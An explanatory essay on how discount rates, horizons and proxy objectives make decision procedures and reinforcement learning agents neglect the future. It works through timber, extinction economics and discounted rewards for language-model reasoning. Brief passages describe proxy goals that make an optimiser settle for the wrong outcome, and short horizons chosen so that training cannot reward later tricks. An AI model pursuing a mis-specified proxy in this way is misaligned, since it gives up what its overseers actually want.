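# How a wrong discount rate or proxy goal makes a decision procedure neglect the future

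## What an objective says about time

A decision procedure is any rule, program or trained model that picks actions by comparing their expected results. It compares them using an objective, which is the quantity that a designer sets the procedure to maximise, such as the income of a business, the net benefit of a road scheme or the chance of winning a game. Most actions have results that arrive at different times, so the objective also has to set how much a later result counts relative to an earlier one. The usual method is discounting, which reduces the weight of a result by a constant percentage for each period of delay. Economists have used this method since Paul Samuelson set it out in 1937, and it is also standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If the percentage is too high, or the objective leaves out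 results that matter, a procedure that works exactly as built can give up a much better future for a small early gain.

Consider a program that manages a stand of timber, which would bring the owner $1 million if felled now or $2 million if left to grow for five years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the $2 million is worth $1.57 million today, so the program waits. At 20%, it is worth $0.80 million, so the program fells the trees now. The choice changes at just under 15%, the rate at which five years of discounting cancels a doubling in value.

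The decision depends on what the objective measures as well as on the discount rate. Suppose the designer has the program maximise hectares harvested instead of income, because area is easy to measure. Both options clear the same area, so the extra growth adds nothing to the score, and any discounting makes felling now score higher. Small errors in what an objective counts can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a constructed example in which even a slight reward for reaching an intermediate state makes the top-scoring policy stay there and never go on to the real goal.

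The program also needs a horizon, the point after which results do not count. With a three-year budget window, the sale in year five is not counted, so waiting scores zero against $1 million at any discount rate. The designer can fix this by adding a terminal value, an amount assigned to whatever remains at the horizon (here, the growing trees).

### The discounted sum

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses the same numbers without the trees. One action gives 1 point at once, and another gives 2 points after five steps. Reinforcement learning describes such problems with four terms. A state is the situation at the moment of choice, such as the age of the stand. An action is something the procedure can do in that state, such as felling the trees or waiting. A reward is the number the objective assigns to the result of one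 time step, such as that year's income. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, such as "fell at thirty years, otherwise wait". *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the general form, in which a policy assigns each action a probability, so the choice can be random.

The value of a policy is then the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

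$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the weights on successive rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) ranks one course of events at least as high as another exactly when its discounted sum of rewards is at least as large. Changing γ can therefore reverse the ranking even if every reward stays the same.

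Economists usually state a discount rate r instead of a factor. The two convert as

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

so 5% a year corresponds to a yearly factor of about 0.952. They run in opposite directions: a higher factor gives the future more weight, a higher rate gives it less. The vocabulary invites mistakes, because many reinforcement learning researchers, Naik and colleagues among them, call γ itself the "discount rate".

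Compounding makes modest differences in the rate very large over long delays.

| Discount rate per year | Discount factor per year | Weight of a result 100 years away | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.37 | 101 years |
| 3% | 0.971 | 0.052 | 34 years |
| 7% | 0.935 | 0.0012 | 15 years |

A loss of $1 billion a century from now counts as $370 million at 1% and as about $1.2 million at 7%.

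The last column gives the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so a reward of 1 at every step forever has the same value as an undiscounted reward of 1 for that many steps. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, offer it as a rule of thumb for how far ahead a program optimises. The weights shrink gradually and do not drop to zero at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, and about 37% of the total weight lies further out than that. A reward beyond the horizon can therefore still decide the choice if it is big enough.

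### Steps, seconds and years

How far ahead a discount factor extends depends on how long each step lasts. With γ = 0.99, a program that takes one-second steps gives little weight to anything beyond the next few minutes, while a planner that takes one-year steps still gives substantial weight to outcomes a century away.

| Length of one step | Effective horizon at γ = 0.99 | Delay at which weight falls to 10% | Weight of a result one year away |
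|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 100 seconds | 3.8 minutes | practically 0 |
| One day | 100 days | 229 days | 0.026 |
| One year | 100 years | 229 years | 0.99 |

Programs that drive cars often work in steps of a tenth of a second. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates that at this pace, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 cuts a reward to 10% of its value in 22.9 seconds and to 1% in 45.8 seconds. An event a minute away therefore has almost no influence on the decision, even though 0.99 seems to give the future a lot of weight.

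If γ is the discount factor for one unit of time, the factor for a step of length δt is γ^δt. Tallec and colleagues also multiply the reward rate by δt, so that a program does not appear to earn more just because it takes more steps in the same time. Suppose a controller acts 10 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which gives it an effective horizon of 10 seconds. If an engineer speeds it up to 50 actions a second to make it react faster but leaves the factor at 0.99, the horizon shrinks to 2 seconds. To keep the 10-second horizon, the engineer has to raise the factor to 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998. Under a fixed factor, the horizon in real time shrinks towards zero as steps get shorter.

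Small differences in γ change the effective horizon most when γ is close to 1. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2, used steps of 0.133 seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) multiplies the effective horizon by the step length to get game time, and reports a horizon of 180 seconds for a factor of 0.9993. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, which was meant to favour destroying towers and winning over quick gains such as kills. That factor gives a horizon of roughly 14 minutes, more than four times as long, although the two factors differ by only about one part in two thousand.

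In a language model, a step is usually a token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and training often gives a single reward when the response is complete. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a discount factor γ below 1 would then shrink the reward for longer answers. At γ = 0.99, the reward for a correct answer, discounted back to the first token, would be about 37% of its full value if the answer had 100 tokens and about 0.004% if it had 1,000. Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, which is safe because a response ends and the sum of rewards stays finite. Even then, the objective counts what happens after the response only if the reward somehow reflects it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that discounting may become relevant again for models that call tools, run code and browse the web, since those actions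 are separate decisions with different long-term consequences.

### Discounting as a description and as a device

Sometimes a discount factor reflects a fact about the world, such as the interest rate. The timber owner could sell today, put $1 million in the bank at 5% and have $1.28 million in five years, so discounting at 5% compares waiting with an option the owner really has.

A discount factor can also account for the chance that the whole process ends. Suppose fire has a 2% chance of destroying the stand in any year. The trees survive five years with probability 0.98⁵, about 0.90, so the expected income from waiting falls from $2 million to $1.81 million before interest. If a process stops with probability 1−γ at every step, it is still running at step t with probability γ^t. Its expected total reward without discounting therefore equals the discounted sum. Its expected lifetime is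 1/(1−γ) steps, the same as the effective horizon. A single factor can combine interest and fire risk. With 5% interest and a 2% annual risk, the factor is 0.98/1.05, or 0.933 a year, and the later sale is worth $1.42 million today.

This reading holds only if the chance of ending is the same in every state, whatever the procedure does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant factor may be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions. If thinning the trees would halve the fire risk, a program with a fixed γ leaves the years saved out of the value of thinning, because γ is the same whether or not the trees are thinned.

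Many tasks have no interest rate and no natural end. Naik and colleagues list routing internet packets, managing warehouse stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. Designers of such systems often add a discount factor anyway, mainly to keep an endless sum of rewards finite and to make learning more stable. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting and treat the factor as part of the solution method rather than the problem. Knox similarly distinguishes the problem's discount factor, which determines how to score a policy, from the learning algorithm's. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, the algorithm's factor is usually 0.99 or lower.

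Whether an artificial discount factor changes the decision depends on how the algorithm uses it. Naik and colleagues show that if one averages a policy's discounted values over the states it visits, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it, the result is proportional to the policy's long-run average reward per step. Under that measure, every γ below 1 gives the same ranking of policies, so the choice of γ does not affect the decision. Common algorithms such as Q-learning instead estimate the discounted value of each action in the current state and take the action with the highest estimate, so a low γ does lead them to favour the 1 point now over the 2 points later. An engineer who adjusts γ to steady the training may therefore be changing the task without noticing.

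### What "wrong" can mean

If the timber program fells the trees today, people can object for quite different reasons, and its discount rate may be wrong according to one of them and fine according to the others.

The owner may say that this is not what they wanted. By Knox's test, an objective matches a person's wishes if it ranks outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, as that person would. An objective can fail this test even without discounting. In one of Knox's examples, a car that makes progress over four stretches and crashes earns 1 point for each stretch and loses 1 for the crash, for a total of 3, while a car that stays safely parked earns 0. Of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving that allowed the comparison, seven ranked a drive that crashed halfway above staying parked.

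A mismatch in time preference can be harder to repair, because there may be no correct discount factor to find. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a walker on a cliffside with three parallel paths, who can jump down a level but never climb back up. Pitis assigns a value of 100 to walking the low path forever, 0 to the middle path and 50 to the high path, and also assigns values to routes that switch partway. These preferences don't look irrational, but no model with one state per path and a fixed discount factor can reproduce them. Fitting the high path and the switching routes at γ = 0.9 gives the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis notes that fixed discounting was originally justified on practical grounds, and that nobody had established it as a general model of people's preferences.

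The village downstream, which relies on the trees to hold back floods, has a different complaint. Even if the owner sincerely wants a 20% rate and the program applies it faithfully, the villagers can still say that nobody should weigh their future losses that way. This objection is ethical, so checking the program against its owner's wishes cannot settle it. The disagreement is sharpest over pure time preference, the practice of counting wellbeing itself for less merely because it comes later, which climate economists have long debated.

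The discount rate may also not reflect anyone's preference about time. Suppose the owner wanted 5%, but the programmer used a lower discount factor, which gives the future less weight, because training ran more smoothly. The algorithm then felled the trees early because of a choice made to help training. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as common practice. Ideally the factor comes from the task, but with neural networks a lower one generally gives much more stable performance, even when the task includes no discounting. The felled trees don't show whether the owner was impatient or the programmer wanted stable training, so someone has to ask how the factor was chosen.

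## How a discount factor that is too low changes the chosen plan

A low discount factor does the most damage when a small reward is close and a large one is far away. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, reduces this to a single choice. An agent (a program that acts) starts at one end of a row of states. It can stay there and earn a small reward ε at every step forever, or it can move H steps to the other end, earning nothing on the way, and then earn 1 at every step forever.

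The discounted value of staying is

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The walk pays nothing for the first H steps, so its value starts with the weight γ^H:

$$\gamma^H + \gamma^{H+1} + \gamma^{H+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

Both have the same denominator, so the agent stays whenever ε is greater than γ^H. Its decision changes at γ = ε^(1/H).

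Suppose ε is 0.01 and the walk takes 500 steps. The agent then walks only if γ is above about 0.991. With γ = 0.99, it values staying at 1.00 and walking at 0.66, so it stays and earns 0.01 per step, when walking would have earned it 1 per step in the long run. With γ = 0.992, it values staying at 1.25 and walking at 2.25, so it walks.

The agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has accurate information about the far end and calculates correctly. After a million steps it is still in the same state, 500 steps from the large reward, so it makes the same choice. If it started 50 steps along the row, however, it would walk the remaining 450, because from there the large reward is worth more than going back.

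The longer the walk, the more patient the agent needs to be. With ε at 0.01, its effective horizon has to be a little over a fifth of the walk, which is about 109 steps for a walk of 500 and about 1,090 for a walk of 5,000. A bigger reward for staying also raises the threshold discount factor. At ε = 0.5, the threshold for the 500-step walk is 0.9986, so many more discount factors lead to the wrong choice, but that choice loses half the long-run reward instead of nearly all of it.

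### The Blackwell discount factor

In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proposed a standard that requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. A policy that meets this standard also has the highest possible long-run average reward. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) define the Blackwell discount factor, γ_Bw, as the lowest value above which every policy that is optimal under discounting also meets Blackwell's standard. In Denis's example, γ_Bw is ε^(1/H). A designer who sets γ above γ_Bw can use an ordinary discounted method and still get a plan that is best in the long run.

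Such a value exists in every finite problem, meaning one with a limited number of states and actions. The proof goes as follows.

1. It is enough to consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, because one of these is always optimal. There are finitely many of them. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024.
2. The value of each such policy is the solution of a set of linear equations that contain γ. As γ varies, that solution is a ratio of two polynomials.
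3. The difference between two policies' values is then also a ratio of polynomials. Unless the two are equal everywhere, the difference is zero at only a finite number of points, and the ranking of the two policies can change only at those points.
4. Take the highest such point over all pairs of policies and all starting states. It lies below 1, and no ranking changes above it.

The argument holds only if the problem is finite. If the agent could start in rows of every possible length, the thresholds would get arbitrarily close to 1, and no single discount factor below 1 would be high enough for all of them.

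*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same reasoning divides the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. An analyst can therefore scan the range for the points where the plan changes. The segments need not run in order from short-sighted plans to far-sighted ones. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options. The first pays 1 immediately. The second pays nothing now, pays 6 at the next step, and takes away 8 at the step after that. The third pays nothing now, pays 8/3 at the next step, and takes away 16/9 at the step after that.

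At γ = 0.2 the immediate payment of 1 is best, as it is with no discounting at all. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the option with the loss of 8 scores highest. At 0.4 it is worth 2.40 − 1.28 = 1.12, because the agent gives more weight to the gain of 6 but still heavily discounts the later loss. Someone who raised γ from 0.2 to 0.4 to make the agent more far-sighted would therefore get a worse plan. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that such reversals can occur any number of times and at any chosen values of γ, even with only two policies. A further increase in γ is sure to leave the plan unchanged only above the Blackwell discount factor.

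The example also shows why published thresholds can differ. The immediate payment stays optimal from 0.5 upwards, but at exactly 0.75 the last option ties with it. Grand-Clément and Petrik put the Blackwell discount factor at 0.75 because an algorithm using that value could return either plan. Dewanto and Gallagher use the same symbol for the discount factor from which a given policy remains optimal, which is 0.5 here.

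### Why nobody can simply look the threshold up

In Denis's example, a designer who knows the distance, the small reward and the large reward can easily calculate the threshold for γ. Denis proves that if the designer knows only two of these, then for any γ they pick, some problem matches the two known values and still makes the agent settle for the small reward. For example, if the designer knows both rewards but not the distance, the large reward could be far enough away that the agent settles for the small one.

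Most real problems have many more unknowns than that. A learning agent usually starts without knowing what its actions do or what rewards they bring, and is trained to find out. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the threshold is hard to determine even with full knowledge of the problem. It also varies between versions of the same task. In their tests on three families of problems, it changed when they altered the number of states or a constant in the reward.

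One way round this is to choose a γ so high that it must exceed the threshold. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) calculate such a γ from only the number of states, the size of the largest reward and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. They also construct problems in which the threshold is extremely close to 1. In one, which works like a lottery, the agent can either do nothing and earn nothing or pay 1 for a ticket. If a coin then lands heads 20 times in a row, the agent earns 1 per step for ever. After any tails, it returns to the start and can buy another ticket.

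Suppose an agent can buy lottery tickets for about 1 each, and roughly one ticket in a million wins an income of 1 per step. In the long run, buying tickets is clearly right, because the agent eventually wins and then collects the income forever. But the agent will buy a ticket only if it values that income at about a million or more. The income's present value is roughly 1 divided by the discount rate, so the rate has to be below about one in a million per step. An agent with γ = 0.9999, which most engineers would consider very patient, values the income at only about 10,000 and never buys a ticket.

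This problem has only 21 states. For any problem of that size with coin-flip chances and rewards no larger than 1, the general guarantee of Allamigeon and colleagues requires a discount rate below about one in three trillion. A rate that low is safe but of little practical use, because the work of computing a discounted policy grows with 1/(1−γ). Nobody yet knows whether the rate needed for the worst problems is nearer to one in a million or one in three trillion.

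*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers training language models on a fixed set of reasoning problems, each of which ends after a limited number of steps. Each problem then has its own threshold below 1 for the discount factor γ, and the highest of these is the threshold for the whole set. A suitable γ therefore exists for the training problems, but this argument does not give its value. A new problem that takes longer to solve may have a higher threshold than any training problem.

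### Thresholds and losses in small tasks

Most of the calculated or measured thresholds come from small artificial tasks. Dewanto and Gallagher trained an agent by Q-learning to navigate a small grid, and put the threshold discount factor at about 0.83. With lower factors, the agent learned policies that earned less reward per step in the long run. With factors closer to 1, it learned more slowly. A factor of 0.83 gives an effective horizon of about six steps, which was enough because nothing on the grid was far away.

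In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested a simulated agent that could, at any step, take a reward of 4 and return to the start. If it refused the 4 six times in a row, it received 1,000 and could begin again. The agent knew the rules, so any difference in its behaviour came from the discount factor, γ, or from the way it planned. Over 200 steps it collected 792 points with γ at 0.4 or below, and 33,000 with γ at 0.6 or above. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two plans.

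The agent needed a higher discount factor to switch to waiting than its objective required. By exact calculation, waiting becomes the better choice near γ = 0.36, but at γ = 0.4 the agent kept taking the 4. The most likely reason is that it planned by sampling possible futures instead of working through all of them. A designer who calculates a threshold on paper should leave some room for an imperfect planner.

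Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, discusses an agent that can make either of two rounds. The printer round takes five steps and pays 5 at the end. The mail round takes ten steps and pays 20. (Schneckenreither's text gives the mail reward as 10, but the averages and the threshold stated alongside it require 20.) The printer round thus earns 1 per step and the mail round 2. In ten steps the agent can do two printer rounds or one mail round, so the mail round wins when

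$$20\gamma^{10} > 5\gamma^5 + 5\gamma^{10}, \qquad \text{that is, when } \gamma^5 > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

This gives a threshold discount factor of 0.8027. Although the problem contains only one decision, an earlier publication had put the threshold at 0.75, which Schneckenreither corrected. A designer who relied on the old figure and chose 0.78 would have had an agent that did printer rounds forever, earning half the possible income.

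All three thresholds lie well below 0.99, a common setting, so an engineer who tested an agent with that setting only on tasks like these would find no problem. But the rewards in these tasks arrive within about ten steps. Success on them doesn't show that 0.99 is high enough for a reward 500 steps away, and with the numbers at the start of this section it is too low.

A discount factor just above the threshold may still fail in practice. Denis tested this with a learning algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, a policy whose discounted value is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Denis calculated the threshold for a small stay-or-walk problem and set γ above it by less than one part in a billion. In all five runs, the agent learned to stay. The two plans differed in discounted value by about 0.0005, and the tolerance was 0.05, so the algorithm met its guarantee even though the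 agent missed nearly all of the long-run reward. With γ at 0.85, about 0.003 higher, the agent learned the better plan in all five runs.

The experiment is small, and Denis also doubled the tolerance in the second set of runs, so the two sets differ in more than γ. The second success was also partly luck, because the plans' values differed by only about 0.0025, still far less than the tolerance. But the first failure has a general cause. Near the threshold, the two plans have almost the same discounted value, however different they are in the long run, so an algorithm that accepts a nearly optimal plan can return either. Raising γ toward the right value therefore doesn't improve the plan gradually, because the agent keeps staying until at some point it switches to walking.

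### What the standard error bound measures

One well-known formula seems to say how much a low discount factor costs. Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer proved it in 2008, and Dewanto and Gallagher quote it in this form:

$$\max_s \left| v^*_{\gamma_{Bw}}(s) - v^*_{\gamma}(s) \right| \;\le\; \frac{(\gamma_{Bw}-\gamma)\, r_{max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_{Bw})}$$

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, and v*(s) is the value of the best policy from state s under the discount factor in the subscript. With a threshold of 0.99, an actual setting of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the right-hand side is 0.09/(0.1 × 0.01) = 90. The most that any policy can be worth at γ = 0.99 is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The right-hand side is 90% of that maximum, but this alone does not show that the lower setting can lose 90% of the achievable value.

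The formula does not show that, because its left-hand side compares two values computed with different discount factors. If an agent has only one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, its value is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9. The difference of 90 is exactly what the bound allows, but it comes entirely from discounting the same rewards differently. The agent does the same thing in both cases, so it loses no reward by using the lower discount factor.

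Measuring the loss from a short-sighted plan requires scoring it and the alternative with the same factor. The agent in the earlier example, with γ = 0.99, stays put for 0.01 a step. If its owner's real factor is 0.999, staying is worth 10 and walking is worth 606, so the owner loses 596 because the agent's factor is too low.

The bound is still useful as an upper limit on the true loss, measured at γ_Bw, if no reward is negative. In that case, a fixed plan is worth at least as much under a higher discount factor as under a lower one, so the short-sighted plan's value at γ_Bw is no lower than its value at γ. In the example above, though, the bound only places the loss between 0 and 90 out of 100, which is hardly enough to decide anything.

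Denis proposes a direct measure called Blackwell regret. For an agent whose γ is too low, it is the difference in value between a Blackwell-optimal policy and the agent's own, with both scored at the threshold. This puts the two policies on one scale but can understate the loss. In the stay-or-walk example, the two plans are worth the same at the threshold, so the regret from the starting state is zero even though the agent gives up 99% of its long-run reward. The owner learns more by scoring both plans at the discount factor they care about, or by long-run average reward, which some designers use as the objective.

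### When the loss is permanent

An owner who notices that the agent is standing still can raise γ, and the agent will set off. The delay loses some value, but the large reward is still available. Other short-sighted plans destroy the source of the later reward, and changing γ afterwards cannot restore it.

In *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark found that killing every animal can maximise the present value of profits, even for a single owner who has no competitors and full control of the stock. Overfishing and overhunting had usually been explained by competition. If nobody owns a resource, each hunter takes what the others would otherwise take.

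The simplest version of the model has a stock of x animals that grows each year by

$$F(x) = r x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

This is logistic growth, where r is the growth rate of a small stock, not a discount rate, and K is the capacity, the largest number of animals the habitat can support. The stock grows slowly when it is small, because few animals can breed, and when it is near K, because food or space runs short. It grows fastest at half the capacity. Every animal sells for the same price, harvesting costs nothing, and the owner can harvest as fast as they like.

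The owner has to decide whether to sell one more animal or leave it to breed. If they sell it, the money earns the discount rate δ (delta) each year. If they leave it, it adds to next year's growth by the slope of the growth curve, r(1 − 2x/K). This slope falls as the stock gets bigger. The owner should therefore let the stock grow as long as the slope is above δ, sell animals when it is below, and hold the stock at the level where the two are equal:

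$$r\left(1 - \frac{2x}{K}\right) = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{r}\right)$$

With no discounting, the owner keeps the stock at half of capacity and takes the largest harvest that can continue forever. Any positive discount rate lowers the best stock size. The table assumes a capacity of 100,000 animals, a growth rate of 5% and a stock that starts at full capacity. It gives present values as multiples of the price of one animal.

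| Discount rate δ | Best stock to keep | Yearly harvest | Present value of the best plan | Present value of selling every animal now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 1,200 | 180,000 | 100,000 |
| 3% | 20,000 | 800 | 106,667 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

At a discount rate of 1%, the owner sells 60,000 animals at once and harvests 1,200 a year from the remaining 40,000. All the later harvests are worth 120,000 today, twice as much as the first sale. At 3%, keeping a breeding stock is still best, but it is worth only about 7% more than killing all the animals at once. At 5%, it no longer pays to keep any. An owner who kept 50,000 animals would get 50,000 from the first sale and 25,000 from all later harvests, for a total of 75,000, a quarter less than from killing them all.

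A discount rate of 5% a year is not extreme. It gives an effective horizon of 21 years and may well match what the owner can earn elsewhere. It leads to extinction here because even a small, uncrowded stock grows by only 5% a year, so the animals are a poorer investment than the bank. If the species multiplied by 50% a year, the same owner would keep the stock at 45% of capacity. The danger is greatest for animals that breed slowly, such as large whales.

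The result also depends on the assumption that the price is constant. If the price rises by 2% a year, each animal left alive breeds and also gains 2% in value a year, so the formula should use δ minus 2%. An owner with a 5% discount rate then keeps 20,000 animals, just as one with a 3% rate does when the price is constant. The owner's objective in the model also counts only sales. It omits any value people place on the living animals and any benefit to other species that depend on them, so an extinction that is best for the owner may be a large loss to everyone else.

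Clark's conditions for extinction are stricter than the simple formula. The discount rate has to exceed the population's maximum growth rate by a sufficient margin, and the owner has to be able to make an immediate profit on the last remaining animals. The second condition matters because harvesting usually costs money, and the cost per animal tends to rise as the population shrinks. A crew that filled its hold in a week when whales were plentiful may search for months when few are left.

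Suppose each animal sells for $100 and costs $2 million divided by the number of animals left to harvest. That cost is $20 an animal at full capacity and $100 at 20,000 animals, which leaves no profit, so the owner never takes the stock below 20,000, however impatient they are. They stop well before that because a larger stock also makes every later harvest cheaper. At a discount rate of 5%, where the model without costs ends in extinction, the best stock is about 37,000. At 20% it is about 24,000.

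This protection fails if the last animals are still profitable to catch. Fish that gather in dense schools can be cheap to net even when few schools are left, and a rare animal may fetch a price that pays for a long search. Suppose the cost per animal rises ever more steeply as the stock thins but always stays below the price. Under logistic growth, extinction is then never the best plan at a discount rate below r, and always the best at 2r or above. For the stock in the table, the owner would start to prefer extinction at a discount rate between 5% and 10% a year, depending on how profitable the last few animals are to catch.

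## Why designers shorten the horizon

Designers often choose a low discount factor even when they care about the distant future. Many do it because learning is faster and steadier with a short horizon. Some do it for safety, because training that ignores later rewards cannot teach a program a trick that is rewarded only later.

### Finite sums, convergence and noise

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Without it, a policy that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total reward, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that nobody can rank two infinite values.

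Discounting also makes repeated updates converge. Many algorithms start with a guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly replace it with the reward plus γ times the current guess for the next state. If the guess for the next state is off by 10 points and γ is 0.9, the new guess is off by 9. After 44 rounds, the largest error is below 1% of its original size. At γ = 0.99 this takes 459 rounds, and at 0.999 about 4,600. At γ = 1, the errors are not guaranteed to shrink.

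The third reason is that a longer horizon makes returns noisier. Suppose an action raises the next reward by 1 and changes nothing after that, while every reward also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The discounted sum then has a standard deviation of 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99. The action's advantage is the same in both cases, but at 0.99 the agent needs nearly ten times as many trials to detect it.

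### Discounting as a brake on overfitting

A low γ makes the agent ignore part of the future but estimate the rest more accurately. More data reduces the estimation error but not the error from ignoring part of the future, so the case for a low γ is strongest when data is scarce.

Researchers worked out much of this between 2009 and 2020. Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer, and later Nan Jiang and colleagues, argued that a program with little data can do better with a lower discount factor than the task specifies. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) then showed that in temporal-difference learning, a common way to estimate values, the lower factor acts as a regulariser, which is anything that stops a model from fitting chance patterns in its data.

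Temporal-difference learning compares the current estimate for a state, V(s), with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, V(s′). It then moves V(s) some way towards closing the difference. Let γ_e be the factor the designer really cares about and γ the lower one used in training. Multiplying the difference by γ_e/γ gives

$$\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\Big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\Big] = \frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\,r + \gamma_e V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s)$$

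An update with a lower discount factor works like an ordinary update at the true factor, except that the rewards are slightly larger and an extra term pulls the value estimate towards zero. If the true factor is 0.99 and the designer trains with 0.9, the rewards grow by 10% and the pull is 10% of the estimate. The pull shrinks estimates that are high only because of a few lucky runs, but it does little for states the agent rarely visits, because it acts only on states that appear in the data.

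Amit and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 randomly generated 4 × 4 grids. They estimated the value of each square from simulated walks of 50 steps and compared the estimates with the true values at γ = 0.99. When they had few walks, a lower discount factor made the estimates clearly more accurate, and the results were similar when they scored only the ranking of the squares. In further tests, the lower factor helped more when the data covered the squares evenly. It also helped more when the walks drifted slowly around the grid, so that a short record was a poor sample of the whole.

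A standard penalty on large parameters improved the estimates about as much as lowering the discount factor did. But if the program stores a separate value for each state and the data covers the states evenly, the two methods are mathematically equivalent, apart from the scale of the rewards, so the penalty shortens the horizon too. Nothing on a 4 × 4 grid is far away, so these tests could not measure the harm a short horizon does when a large reward is distant.

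A low discount factor can also make up for a mismatch between the training objective and the real one. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task in which an agent has 12 steps to collect objects and its score is the undiscounted total. With a high factor, the agent plans as though it had unlimited time, so it heads for the large object first and runs out of time for the small one. With a low factor, it picks up the small object on the way and gets both. In another of their tasks, where wind may blow the agent into a penalty, an intermediate factor works best.

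### Training language models to reason briefly

A designer may also want discounting for its own sake. Language models that reason before they answer use computing time for every token, so a shorter route to the right answer is better. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* builds this preference into the reward:

$$R = \gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

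Here K is the number of reasoning tokens, excluding the final answer, and r_correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for correct formatting is not discounted. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the automatic checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. The researchers also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, because strong pressure to be brief can make a model stop early and lose its ability to reason.

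The table gives some of the results. MATH and OLYMPIAD contain competition problems, and AIME is an American contest for strong high-school students.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
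| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Across all twelve combinations of model and test, responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The gain on AIME amounts to fewer than two of the contest's 30 questions, so it is less impressive than it looks. The close match in accuracy is partly due to how the researchers chose γ. Of the several values they tried, they kept the one that gave the shortest responses while matching the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. Still, the match carried over to test problems, including sets the larger models had not trained on.

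A discount factor γ that is too low favours answers that are shorter but less often right. Suppose a model can write 100 reasoning tokens and be right 90% of the time, or write 300 and be right 95% of the time. At γ = 0.999, the short answer is worth 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.81 and the long one 0.95 × 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.70, so training pushes the model towards the less accurate option. The long answer is worth more only if γ is above about 0.9997. In experiments with a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ reliably shortened its answers and in some cases made them less accurate. Because a single γ discounts tokens at the same rate in every problem, accuracy is likely to fall first on hard problems that need long reasoning.

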